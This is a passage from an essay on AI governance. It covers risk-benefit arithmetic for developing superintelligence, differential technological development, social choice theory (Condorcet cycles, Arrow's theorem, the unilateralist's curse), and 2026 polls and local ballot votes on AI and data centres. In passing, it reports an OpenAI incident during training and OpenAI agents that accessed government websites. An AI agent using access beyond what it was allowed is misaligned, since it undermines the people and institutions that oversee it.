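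When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite income justifies only a small risk, because people's utility is already fairly near its upper limit. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do and, as Jones points out, are "in the same units" as the risk of dying.

In that last column, Jones assumes that the longer lives come only from the dangerous AI. If a narrower system could help find the same cures, people could have most of the benefit without most of the risk. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people would disagree, because extinction would also prevent future generations from existing.

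Jones's 2023 calculation leaves out spending to make AI safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) includes it. If Americans value avoiding death at about $10 million each, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of the cases Jones considers, it would be worth spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI, even if future generations counted for nothing. This result seems more useful than the cutoffs, because a government can act on it without first agreeing on γ.

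### What another year of delay buys

People also die while they wait. The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who are alive now, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it at once, with a probability x of killing everybody, would lengthen their lives on average if

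(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

That compares launching now with never launching, but most people who want a delay want something in between. Suppose that safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. When the risk is 20 per cent, another year of research lowers it by 2 percentage points. But about 2.5 per cent of people die in that year, and a launch would have saved four out of five of them, or 2 per cent of the population. On these figures, a society that cared only about its present members would launch once the risk had fallen to about 20 per cent.

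This startling number comes from leaving out everyone who is not yet born. A critic on the forum LessWrong expected people to quote *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a general case for hurrying, although the paper sets aside almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's view all things considered, but that it might form part of a more plausible one. Even among people alive now, the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy.

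Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study the system itself. In many of the cases he calculates, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). But the calculation assumes that all the danger comes at deployment, whereas OpenAI's September 2026 incident happened during training. A more capable system might do damage during the pause, and rivals would be catching up the whole time.

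Standing still also has risks. A world with nuclear weapons runs some risk of nuclear war every year, even if nobody invents anything new. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that technological progress can reduce such risks by producing solutions and by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. The growth rate that minimises total risk is therefore usually above zero and may be high. In an earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) specified that they meant speeding up all technology evenly, and allowed for exceptions when policy is extremely bad or when acceleration itself creates danger. Their argument does not cover speeding up AI alone, because the technologies that might protect people from AI would not speed up as much.

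In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) distinguishes the danger of having an AI system around, which adds up month by month, from the danger of building the next one. Slowing down adds months of the first danger and leaves the second unchanged, unless people use the time to make the systems safer. A pause in which a developer's computers only serve customers would therefore achieve little in the long run.

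Gan imagines a regulator that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe to around 1 per cent and to delay progress by no more than a year, so that a rival cannot overtake. The scenario runs from AI that fully automates programming to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, a developer would get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, figures based on the AI Futures Project's judgements. Meeting the risk limit would take at least 17 months of safety research using all the developer's computing power, and the extra year gives the developer 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator cannot keep both promises on any schedule.

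A developer could do safety research first and then catch up. In the scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so one that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computers to make the progress that half of them would have made a year earlier. It can use the rest for more safety research. If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to work, the risk falls from 75 to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' services. But nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and the result depends on this more than on any other number in the calculation.

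### Changing the order

Slowing all research equally can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in five years and a defence against it in eight, with a 2 per cent chance of disaster in each year between. The total risk over those three years is about 6 per cent. If all research goes at half the speed, the gap grows to six years and the risk rises to about 11 per cent. Bringing only the defence forward by two years, or delaying only the dangerous technology by two, shortens the gap to one year and reduces the risk to 2 per cent.

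Bostrom made this case in 2002 under the name "differential technological development". His main example was nanotechnology, where he wanted defences in place before many countries had weapons based on it. The idea appeals to people who doubt that anyone can stop a technology permanently, because a society may still influence what comes first. In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, including Allan Dafoe, turned it into advice for funders and regulators. They recommended delaying technologies that increase risk and advancing three kinds that reduce it: safety features for a risky technology, defences against it, and substitutes that bring similar benefits with less danger. Solar power, for example, is a substitute for coal, and a narrow program for finding drugs might be a substitute for a general agent that does the same work.

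This requires somebody to know in advance which technologies are protective, and Collingridge would have doubted that anyone could. Even defences can look threatening. Soviet leaders feared that Reagan's missile shield would let the United States attack first and then block whatever missiles the Soviet Union had left.

With AI, the more serious objection is that the protective and the dangerous use often belong to the same system. A developer can't teach a model to find software flaws for the people who repair them and put off the ability to break in until later. But it can change the order of access by giving the model to the people who maintain important software some months before anyone else. This works if the maintainers can find the flaws and get everyone to install the repairs before attackers have an equally good model. They may not have long, because the best open-weight models are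 less than a year behind the best closed ones.

Some protective work is easier to separate from work that adds to the danger. Watching sewage for new viruses does not help anyone make one. A better way to stop a misbehaving agent does not make the agent cleverer, though it may make a company willing to run more agents. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answer people prefer, had a similar effect. Researchers developed it partly to make AI safer, but it also turned language models into products that people wanted to use, and helped start the race to build larger ones.

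Systems that automate AI research are a special case because the same system could work on safety or on its own successor. So a society could not choose which ability came first, but it could require developers to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety. One of the rules Gan studies would do this. Inspectors can count chips fairly easily, but they would find it harder to decide whether a project like reinforcement learning from human feedback should count as safety research.

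## Who should have a say, and can their preferences be combined into one decision?

Someone needs the authority to make developers devote part of their computing power to safety. Developers mostly decide this themselves, along with most other things about the systems they build. The main argument for giving such decisions to a public body is that people who bear a risk should have a say in it.

### The case for public authority

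Acemoglu and Lensman showed that a company will tend to release a dangerous system too early because it bears only part of the damage. Other people bear the rest, including some who never chose to use the system. Cooper (2023), in *Bridging Deliberative Democracy and Deployment of Societal-Scale Technology*, gives the example of ChatGPT, which affected schoolteachers whether or not they used it, because their pupils did. Cooper argues that a small group of developers cannot foresee what will go wrong across so many professions and cannot speak for the people in them. OpenAI asked users for feedback, but they could only rate a single answer and suggest a better one. They could not discuss with each other, or with the company, where people should use the system at all.

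Engineers also have no special expertise in deciding how much risk is worth taking. They can estimate how often a system will fail, but they cannot work out from the code how many failures a society should accept in return for cheaper services, or how much a worker's euro should count in Kasy's formula.

Elected governments could have the final say on AI even if the public does not take part in every decision. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI. He thinks wide participation would take a lot of resources and overlap with what governments already do, and he would prefer to make existing public agencies more democratic. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (2025), Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues answer eight common arguments against democratizing AI, which they consider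 misconceptions.

A government can also have authority over AI while giving the public very little say. In early August 2026 the Trump administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for developers of the most capable models but did not publish it, so citizens can hardly object to its rules. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the framework is voluntary in name only, because the administration had already used export controls against Anthropic.

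### Innovation without permission

Adam Thierer, a researcher at the American free-market think tank R Street Institute, defends "permissionless innovation", which lets people build and sell new things without asking first. Under this approach, governments mostly deal with harm when it appears. The opposite approach, the precautionary principle, lets officials restrict a technology before anyone has proved it harmful. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer argues that precaution leads to fewer services, higher prices and slower growth.

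These losses are easy to overlook because nobody sees the products that were never made. Thierer's main example is nuclear power, which he thinks precautionary regulation has eliminated. The figures Parson cites for deaths from coal partly support this argument, since countries that rejected reactors often burned coal instead. But strict rules are probably also a major reason nuclear accidents have been so rare.

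In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* (2025), Thierer allows an exception for harm that is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". People who worry about the most capable AI systems fear irreversible and catastrophic harm, but few can show that it is highly probable. They may not need to, because waiting was the better choice in the earlier example of a system with only a 20 per cent chance of causing a permanent loss. Thierer's test would have allowed that system to go ahead. Thierer could fairly answer that waiting was better only because people learned the truth in the meantime, and that people usually learn about a technology by using it.

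Critics of public authority also say that lawmakers know too little. According to the legal site Lawfare, many American bills treat AI as a single, unchanging technology, so their definitions may not fit the next models. But governments can employ people who understand the technology. The Washington Examiner reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency, tests new models before launch under agreements with most leading developers. These agreements are voluntary, so a developer could stop cooperating when testing is most needed.

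Governments are also slow, which scholars call the "pacing problem". In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock respond that governments should work hard to keep their options open for when they know more. Delay is expensive for developers because, as the policy analyst Dean Ball points out (quoted in Willison 2026), a developer recovers much of the cost of a leading model in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period is sixteen weeks, a four-week review takes up a quarter of it. A review that delays every competitor by four weeks leaves each with roughly the same sixteen weeks, just later, but this works only if the review covers all the serious competitors, including foreign ones.

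The hardest objection to answer seems to be capture, in which the companies that a regulator supervises come to shape its rules. Thierer warns that large AI companies may want regulation as a "moat" that keeps smaller ones out. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that rules should spare companies not working on the most capable models. That exemption would help small firms, but not those about to catch up with Anthropic. Even without licensing, though, the cost of training has already left only a few companies building the most capable models. A legislature worried about capture could publish the rules and the test results, and forbid officials to move straight from the regulator to a company it supervises.

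In August 2026 David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Fortune (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Civil aviation is a good example, but passengers, airlines and governments all agree that planes should not crash, and there is no such agreement about AI. Rosner and Bakir, in *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, complain that some policymakers present any precaution as hostility to technology. That portrayal is unfair to someone who wants to license general agents but not spelling checkers.

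### Who counts

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) examines proposals to build AI that follows the combined ethical views of society. Baum argues that society has no single combined view for an AI system to discover, because the result depends on whose views count (standing), how those views are identified (measurement), and how they are combined (aggregation). These questions resemble Kasy's three steps for judging automated decisions, and they also come up when a parliament writes a law about AI.

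A self-driving car could learn how to drive from its passengers. They would probably like to arrive sooner, while everyone else would prefer the car to use less energy. In one study that Baum cites, energy efficiency varied by 13 per cent depending on how engineers programmed the car. If only passengers have a say, the car will drive faster and pollute more.

A vote cannot settle who should have a say, because somebody must first decide who votes. Baum gives the example of women in the United States, who got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. One common answer gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects, and another gives it only to those who can be forced to obey the decision. The two groups might be fairly similar for a company's hiring program, but for a general agent that can reach computers anywhere, the first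 includes nearly everybody alive and the second perhaps only the citizens and residents of one country.

This matters especially for foreigners. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people and most of the leading AI developers, so on the second answer the other 96 per cent have almost no say. Lawfare discusses an American ban that shut foreign nationals out of leading American models. The ban also affected American companies, since up to 70 per cent of the technical staff at the leading ones were born abroad. Foreign nationals could not vote against it, but they could use other models, and Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have already built national models on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model. So a country that ignores foreigners may lose some of its influence over what they build.

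A workable compromise is to give the people each system could harm a say in it. Applicants and staff could have a say in a hiring program, and residents in their city's cameras. Governments would have to negotiate with each other about systems whose failures could affect every country.

Future people cannot go elsewhere or negotiate. Bostrom's calculation about when to launch superintelligence left them out, which was a choice about whose preferences count. But if future people were given votes, someone else would have to cast them, and whoever did would decide everything. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, the people born in the next thousand years would outnumber those now alive by about sixteen to one.

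Wales has tried representing future generations without giving them a vote. Since 2016 it has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions. If a public body rejects a recommendation, it has to publish its reasons. This seems a sensible model for decisions about AI. A commissioner can only guess what people in 2200 will want, but the guess that they will want to be alive is much safer than guesses about their other preferences.

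Baum also considers children, animals and AI systems themselves. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and most of them will live with today's decisions for longer than current voters will. If AI systems ever deserved a vote and each copy got one, someone could win an election by making enough copies.

### Finding out what people want

Once a society has decided whose views count, it has to find out what those people think, and the answer can depend on the method. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from this person's driving would speed, while one that learned from their stated views on how it should drive would save energy. Similarly, someone may use a chatbot every day and tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast. Companies tend to cite the usage, and campaigners cite the poll answer. Neither is enough to establish what the person wants,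 because people can enjoy a product and still want the industry to slow down.

How to weigh future effects against present ones is a particular problem for decisions about AI. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future, which found yearly rates from minus 6 per cent to infinity. At minus 6 per cent, a loss in fifty years counts about 22 times as much as the same loss today. At 5 per cent it counts about a twelfth as much, and at an infinite rate it does not count at all. Some of the variation arises because the studies asked about different things, such as money and health, but Baum thinks much of it comes from their methods. An official who chooses the method could therefore determine whether a pause in AI development looks worthwhile.

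Some writers on AI would rather measure what people would want after careful thought. Baum doubts that such thought reliably improves the answer. Moral philosophers think very carefully, and one of them, David Benatar, concluded that people should stop having children. Somebody must also choose how long people reflect, what information they get and whether they think alone or in a group, as the organisers of a citizens' assembly do.

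### A vote that goes in circles

Suppose now that a country has agreed on who counts and knows exactly what everyone thinks. It has three possible technology trajectories to choose from:

- A: companies race to build general agents
- B: the government licenses the developers and sets the pace
- C: developers build only narrow tools

The voters form three equal groups. Enthusiasts want an open race to build general agents, with licensing as their second choice. Planners want licensing, but would choose narrow tools only over a race. Sceptics want narrow tools only, but prefer an open race to licensing because they expect licences to leave a few companies in charge permanently.

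| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | A | B | C |
| Planners | B | C | A |
| Sceptics | C | A | B |

The race beats licensing by two to one, because enthusiasts and sceptics prefer it. Licensing beats narrow tools by two to one, because enthusiasts and planners prefer it. But narrow tools also beat the race by two to one, because planners and sceptics prefer them. Each group's ranking is consistent, but whichever option the country chooses, a majority would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

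In practice a parliament usually votes on two options at a time and drops the loser, so the order of the votes decides the result:

| First vote | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | C beats A | C, narrow tools |
| B beats C | A beats B | A, the race |
| C beats A | B beats C | B, licensing |

Whoever sets the agenda can get any result by leaving the option they favour until last. Michael Levine and Charles Plott used a similar method to influence their own flying club's choice of new aircraft, in a study that Dourado mentions in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*.

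Voters who see what the chair is doing can vote strategically. If the first vote is between A and B, enthusiasts know that A would go on to lose to C, which they like least, so they could vote for B, which would beat C. But even when everybody votes with the last round in mind, each of the three orders still produces a different winner, so a chair who expects strategic voting can get the result they want by picking another order.

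The cycle remains even if the groups are unequal, as long as each has less than half the votes. But the example depends on everyone holding one of these three rankings, out of six possible ones. If each voter were equally likely to hold any of the six, a large electorate would end up in a cycle only about 9 per cent of the time. Real voters also tend to agree more than that, so cycles are probably uncommon, though a chair has good reason to look for one.

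### Arrow's theorem

A better voting method might seem to be the solution. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method can do everything that people would reasonably ask of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions, which in plain words are:

1. The method works whatever rankings people happen to have.
2. It always produces a ranking for society, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
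3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
4. No single person's preferences always prevail.
5. Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

If there are at least three options and more than one voter, no method of turning people's rankings into a ranking for society meets all five conditions.

Majority voting on pairs fails the second condition, as the cycle shows. Many other methods fail the fifth. Suppose three people rank the trajectories ABC and two rank them BCA. Each first choice earns two points and each second choice earns one. B gets 7 points, A gets 6 and C gets 2, so the country adopts licensing. If somebody removes narrow tools from the list before the vote, perhaps because they seem unrealistic, A beats B by three first choices to two and the race goes ahead, even though nobody has changed their mind about racing or licensing.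 Under this method, whoever draws up the list of options has some of the power that the chair had before.

The theorem concerns methods that must work for every possible set of rankings. When nine people in ten want the same thing, nearly any method will choose it, so some political scientists, following William Riker, go too far when they conclude that there is no such thing as the will of the people. The theorem also doesn't support leaving decisions about AI to companies. A board of directors can end up in a cycle too, and a company in which one executive decides everything avoids cycles only by giving up the fourth condition.

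A society can also ask people to grade each option, say from 0 to 10, instead of only ranking them. The theorem then no longer applies, and a strong objection from a few people can outweigh a mild preference of many. But people have a reason to exaggerate their grades, and whoever combines them must assume that one person's 8 means the same as another's. Baum also notes that some people hold values they refuse to trade off against anything else. If one voter thinks it absolutely wrong to build a superintelligence and another thinks it absolutely wrong to forbid research, adding up their grades will not represent either view properly.

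A method that counts contributions instead of people can give a small group too much influence. In 2016 Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever wrote to it on Twitter, and a small, persistent group soon taught it to post obscenities. A public consultation that counts every submission has the same weakness, particularly now that AI can write submissions.

### One scale or several

The cycle disappears if everyone judges the three trajectories on a single scale, such as speed, with narrow tools the slowest, licensing in the middle and the race the fastest. Each person then has a favourite speed and likes an option less the further it is from that speed in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, majority voting always produces a ranking without cycles, and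 the winner is the favourite of the voter in the middle.

If the sceptics cared only about speed, they would rank licensing (B) second, because it is slower than the race (A). B would then beat A with the votes of planners and sceptics, and beat C with the votes of enthusiasts and planners. B would win whatever the order of the votes.

The original rankings do not fit any ordering of the three options on a scale, as Morreau (2025) invites readers to check in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*. Whichever option is in the middle, nobody who judges by that scale will rank it last, but in the cycle each option is somebody's last choice.

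The sceptics in the example ranked the options by how widely ownership would be spread. They put narrow tools first, then the race, then licensing, which they thought would concentrate power. People can also judge the options by which uses they permit, since someone might welcome fast progress in medicine but want none in mass surveillance. People who disagree about AI may therefore be using different criteria, which makes a cycle more likely than if they disagreed only about speed.

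A parliament could vote separately on speed, ownership and use, and look for the middle position on each. This works well if people's views on one issue do not depend on the others. But a voter might accept fast development by a public laboratory and oppose it by a private company. That voter cannot decide on speed until ownership is settled, so the order of the votes matters again. Splitting the question by type of system may work better, because a vote on surveillance cameras need not wait for a vote on agents.

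Discussion can also help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports evidence that deliberation sometimes brings people closer to a common scale, even when they still disagree about the best point on it. For example, AI enthusiasts and sceptics are more likely to agree on what they are arguing about after discussing it, though they may still want opposite things.

### When anyone can go ahead alone

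If society makes no collective decision, each developer decides separately. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this leads to too many risky projects even if every developer means well. Each developer estimates whether a project would do more good than harm, and a harmful project goes ahead if even one of them mistakenly judges it beneficial.

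If N developers each have a probability p of wrongly going ahead with a harmful system, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose that each developer is right 95 per cent of the time, so p is 0.05. With ten developers, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. With twenty, it is 64 per cent. Because new developers keep arriving, this chance can rise even if each developer becomes a little more careful. If p falls to 0.03 while the number of developers doubles from ten to twenty, the chance rises from 40 to about 46 per cent.

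Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859 so that he could hunt them. Many other landowners could have done the same but had not. The rabbits bred so fast that they destroyed large areas of farmland.

One remedy is a majority vote among everyone able to go ahead. If the ten developers vote, and the harmful system gets built only when at least six of them are wrong, the chance of building it falls from 40 per cent to about 3 in a million. This figure is far too low, because real developers read the same research, use similar tests and face similar investors, and so tend to make the same mistakes. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, the chance would be 5 per cent with or without a vote. Shared errors therefore weaken both the curse and the remedy. Developers are also not purely altruistic, and one that expects to profit will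 tend to be too optimistic about its own system.

A developer can also correct for the curse without consulting anybody. If it is the only one willing to go ahead, it should suspect that it has overlooked something, and the more developers there are, the higher its standard for going ahead should be. This takes unusual modesty, particularly in a company that believes it has better judgment than its competitors.

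The same arithmetic counts against vetoes. If all ten developers must agree before a good system can go ahead, and each wrongly refuses with probability 0.05, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one blocks it. This is a serious drawback of Collingridge's proposal, which would give every interested group a veto. The risk may be worth accepting when the system could do permanent damage and refusing it would only cause a delay, but vetoes would be far too cautious for an ordinary product.

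Bostrom and colleagues are unsure who should vote. Only people able to build the system can break the agreement, so it makes sense to include them. But some people lack that ability because they judged the project dangerous and stopped working on it, as some scientists did with mirror bacteria. A vote limited to those able to build the system therefore favours optimists. It also excludes the millions of people the system would affect, which brings back the question of standing.

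*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, points out that people who acted alone have done a great deal of good. Harriet Tubman, for example, acted without slaveholders' consent. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may support such people, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War in 1971. But most of these people were resisting an institution that did not share their idea of the common good, whereas the curse concerns people with the same aim who estimate the consequences differently. Also, nobody can undo the release of an open-weight model. One commenter suggests that people should think unilaterally and act multilaterally, which seems about right for AI. A researcher should be free to disagree publicly with every other laboratory, but should not release a dangerous model alone.

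### Collective control during development

Most proposals for public control concern laws and institutions. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) instead apply voting theory to the decisions made in building an AI system. The first decision is whether to build the system at all for a given purpose. Later decisions cover the data, how people label it, the model's design, what the training rewards, the values the model follows, whether to deploy it and how it behaves in use.

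At the first point, the people affected can vote yes or no, or they can set conditions that the finished system must meet. Suppose that five groups must agree on the highest acceptable error rate for a program that screens job applicants, and propose 1, 2, 3, 5 and 20 per cent. Bachmann and colleagues suggest methods based on the median, which here is 3 per cent. The average would be 6.2 per cent, and the last group could push it above 22 per cent by asking for 100, but the median would stay at 3. This is Black's result again, and it applies because error rates lie on a single scale. Choosing what to measure and setting the limits at the same time is still an unsolved problem.

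Bachmann and colleagues also propose tests for the finished system. They write it as

Y = f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ)

where X is a request, Y is the system's response and each P is what one person or group has said they want. One test, called participation, checks whether anyone would get a result they like better by keeping quiet. Testers can run the system with and without a group's stated wishes and count how often speaking up made things worse for it. Another test asks whether the system ever chose a response when everyone preferred a different one that was available. Equal treatment is not enough on its own, because a system that ignores everybody treats them all equally.

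These tests are useful because without them a company can hold a consultation and never show that it changed anything. But Bachmann and colleagues have not yet tried any of them on a real system. They do not say who the affected people are or how much weight each group should have. They suggest leaving the weights to a democratic process, such as a council that takes expert advice, but somebody would have to choose the council, as Baum would point out. They also have no tested way for people without technical training to express a view on a model's design. They acknowledge that a democratic process can still produce a bad result.

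The framework fits narrow tools best. Bachmann and colleagues assume that each use of a general-purpose system needs its own authorisation, which is reasonable for screening applicants but hard to imagine for an agent that may do many different jobs in a week. People would instead have to authorise broad categories of use, or decide what the agent may access. The developer also stays outside the voting, because it controls f. A law or a contract would have to stop a developer that dislikes the 3 per cent limit from deploying a program that makes more mistakes, because the mathematics does not.

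## What do people decide when they are asked about AI?

In 2026, pollsters asked Americans whether AI was moving too fast, dozens of American communities voted on data centres, and a county in Washington State asked a group of residents how its offices should use AI. People gave fairly clear answers to these quite different questions, but only some of the answers were binding. Hardly anyone has yet had the chance to vote on something as specific as the error rate of a hiring program.

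### Polls on the pace of AI

Hendrix compares five national polls from 2026. Between 55 and 77 per cent of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly |
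| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should US AI companies do about the speed of research and development? | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep to the current pace, or move faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September (published in October) | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast |
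| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly |

The margins of error are between 2.5 and 3.5 points, so chance cannot explain a spread of 22 points. Wording probably explains a lot of it. AP-NORC and Quinnipiac both questioned American adults in the last week of September. AP-NORC asked about the pace of AI development, and 64 per cent said it was too fast. Quinnipiac asked what companies should do, and 77 per cent wanted them to slow down or stop. Some people apparently don't think AI is moving too fast but would still make the companies wait for a safety check, and those two views are compatible.

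The gap between the Quinnipiac and CBS polls is wider, with 30 per cent supporting a stop in the first and 12 per cent in the second. Quinnipiac attached a reason and an end point to both of its cautious options, while CBS only asked whether companies should stop, slow down, keep going or speed up. Some of the gap may be due to the news, because OpenAI confirmed in late September, after the CBS poll, that its agents had accessed government websites.

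Quinnipiac's end point is also vague. Some of the 77 per cent may have imagined a few weeks of testing. But developers cannot yet document safety as rigorously as the aviation industry does, so a strict interpretation could mean stopping development for years. A legislator could cite the same figure to support either a short delay or a long halt.

The difference between 59 per cent worried in January and 71 per cent in October may not mean that worry grew, because Fox asked about the "use" of AI, The Economist asked about its advance, and the two polls used different pollsters. The differences between parties are easier to interpret because they appear within each poll. Democrats were more worried than Republicans in all four polls that published a breakdown. In three of the four, most Republicans also said AI was moving too fast. In the fourth, by CBS, only 41 per cent of Republicans wanted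 companies to slow down or stop. CBS carried out its poll a few days after President Trump rejected a slowdown, and some Republicans may have agreed with him about the policy while still disliking the pace.

Polls about a particular bill are also hard to interpret. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Two-thirds of voters supported it, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). Because the bill contains two proposals, a single figure cannot separate people who want both from people who would ban superintelligence but let other research continue. The pollster also has to describe a long bill in a few words, and the wording matters a great deal because people may never have heard of the bill.

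A poll's sponsor usually has some influence over the questions. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports on a poll of 1,502 registered voters commissioned for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed. Voters of both parties said that the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI, though that wording favours the public. Only half said that AI was moving too fast, a lower share than in any of the other polls that asked about pace, so the sponsor does not seem to have inflated that number.

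The same voters ranked AI last on a list of 13 issues they cared about. That ranking matters more to a politician than whether 55 or 77 per cent want a slowdown, because a member of Congress can safely ignore a large majority if hardly any of those voters will change their vote over the issue. Concern may have grown after September, as more incidents came to light, but asking only about pace would not show it.

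Americans are also unusually worried. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. About half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans. The median across the 25 countries was 34 per cent, and the most common answer was equal concern and excitement. Pew did not ask about the pace of AI development, and it did not survey China, the other leading AI power. But the differences in concern mean that an American majority for slowing down cannot be taken to represent the rest of the world.

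Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, says that polls indicate only broadly how people would judge actual proposals. That seems right. Polls with very different wording show that most Americans are uneasy about the pace of AI, but not how long a pause they would accept or what they would give up for it.

### Votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres. They favoured limits in 40 of them, by the count in Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*. They approved 27 measures against data centres:

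| What the measure did | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Banned data centres | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Banned most of them, or only large ones | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Stopped development for six months | 3 | Maine |
| Introduced zoning rules | 2 | Ohio |
| Required voters to approve certain projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
| Required financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Ohio |
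| Expressed opposition, without legal force | 2 | Illinois |

In the other 13 cases, voters rejected measures that favoured data centres. Seven of these measures would only have expressed support. Four would have rezoned land in Wilmington, Ohio, from residential to industrial use, one would have allowed data centres on a site in Boulder City, Nevada, and one would have upheld an Ohio village's terms for negotiating with a data-centre company. The industry's only success was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centres.

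Nine of the 40 results had no legal force. The places that voted are not a fair sample of the country, because Ohio accounts for 21 of the 41 measures and places usually vote on data centres only when somebody has proposed one or is afraid that somebody will. Still, six earlier local votes in 2026 had gone the same way, and voters in so many places rarely agree so consistently.

David Krueger, who teaches AI at the University of Montreal, argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that voters want a pause on AI development itself, not just on building data centres. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after campaigning for an immediate moratorium on data-centre construction. In New Hampshire, Governor Kelly Ayotte adopted the same idea and was re-elected. Krueger also cites polls in which Americans across the political spectrum favour a pause, and says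 that most would support American companies pausing on their own until Congress acts. He has a stake in this reading because he founded Evitable, a non-profit that warns the public about AI, and advocates an indefinite international moratorium.

The other reading of the votes is that people did not want a data centre near their homes. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports concerns about electricity bills, land use and local control. A large data centre can use as much power as a small city, and neighbours worry that they will have to pay for the new power lines.

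The text of some measures supports this second reading. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that exceeds 50 acres, 20 megawatts of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. This rule would apply to a large enough factory but not to a small data centre, whatever models it ran. In Perry, Ohio, developers of very large data centres must offer the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax breaks. That condition makes sense if people expect the data centres to be built and want them to cover their costs to the community, but it would be odd if people wanted to stop AI.

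The outright bans fit either reading. Someone who wanted to pause AI would vote for a local ban if nothing else was on the ballot, and so would someone who had never thought about superintelligence but disliked the noise. The promises made by Krueger's two governors don't show which reading is right, because both were about construction. A local ban also wouldn't do much to slow AI, since the company can build in another county or country. Krueger agrees that stopping new data centres would not be enough.

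The local reading explains the ballots better, and Krueger's best evidence comes from the polls. But voters can hold both motives. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school in Washington State, told a reporter in one sentence that she was against AI because of what it was doing to the environment and that the nation was getting ahead of itself. Voters like her would count as evidence for both sides. Separate questions about new data centres and about training more capable models would settle the matter, but no ballot in November included them.

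### How a citizens' assembly works

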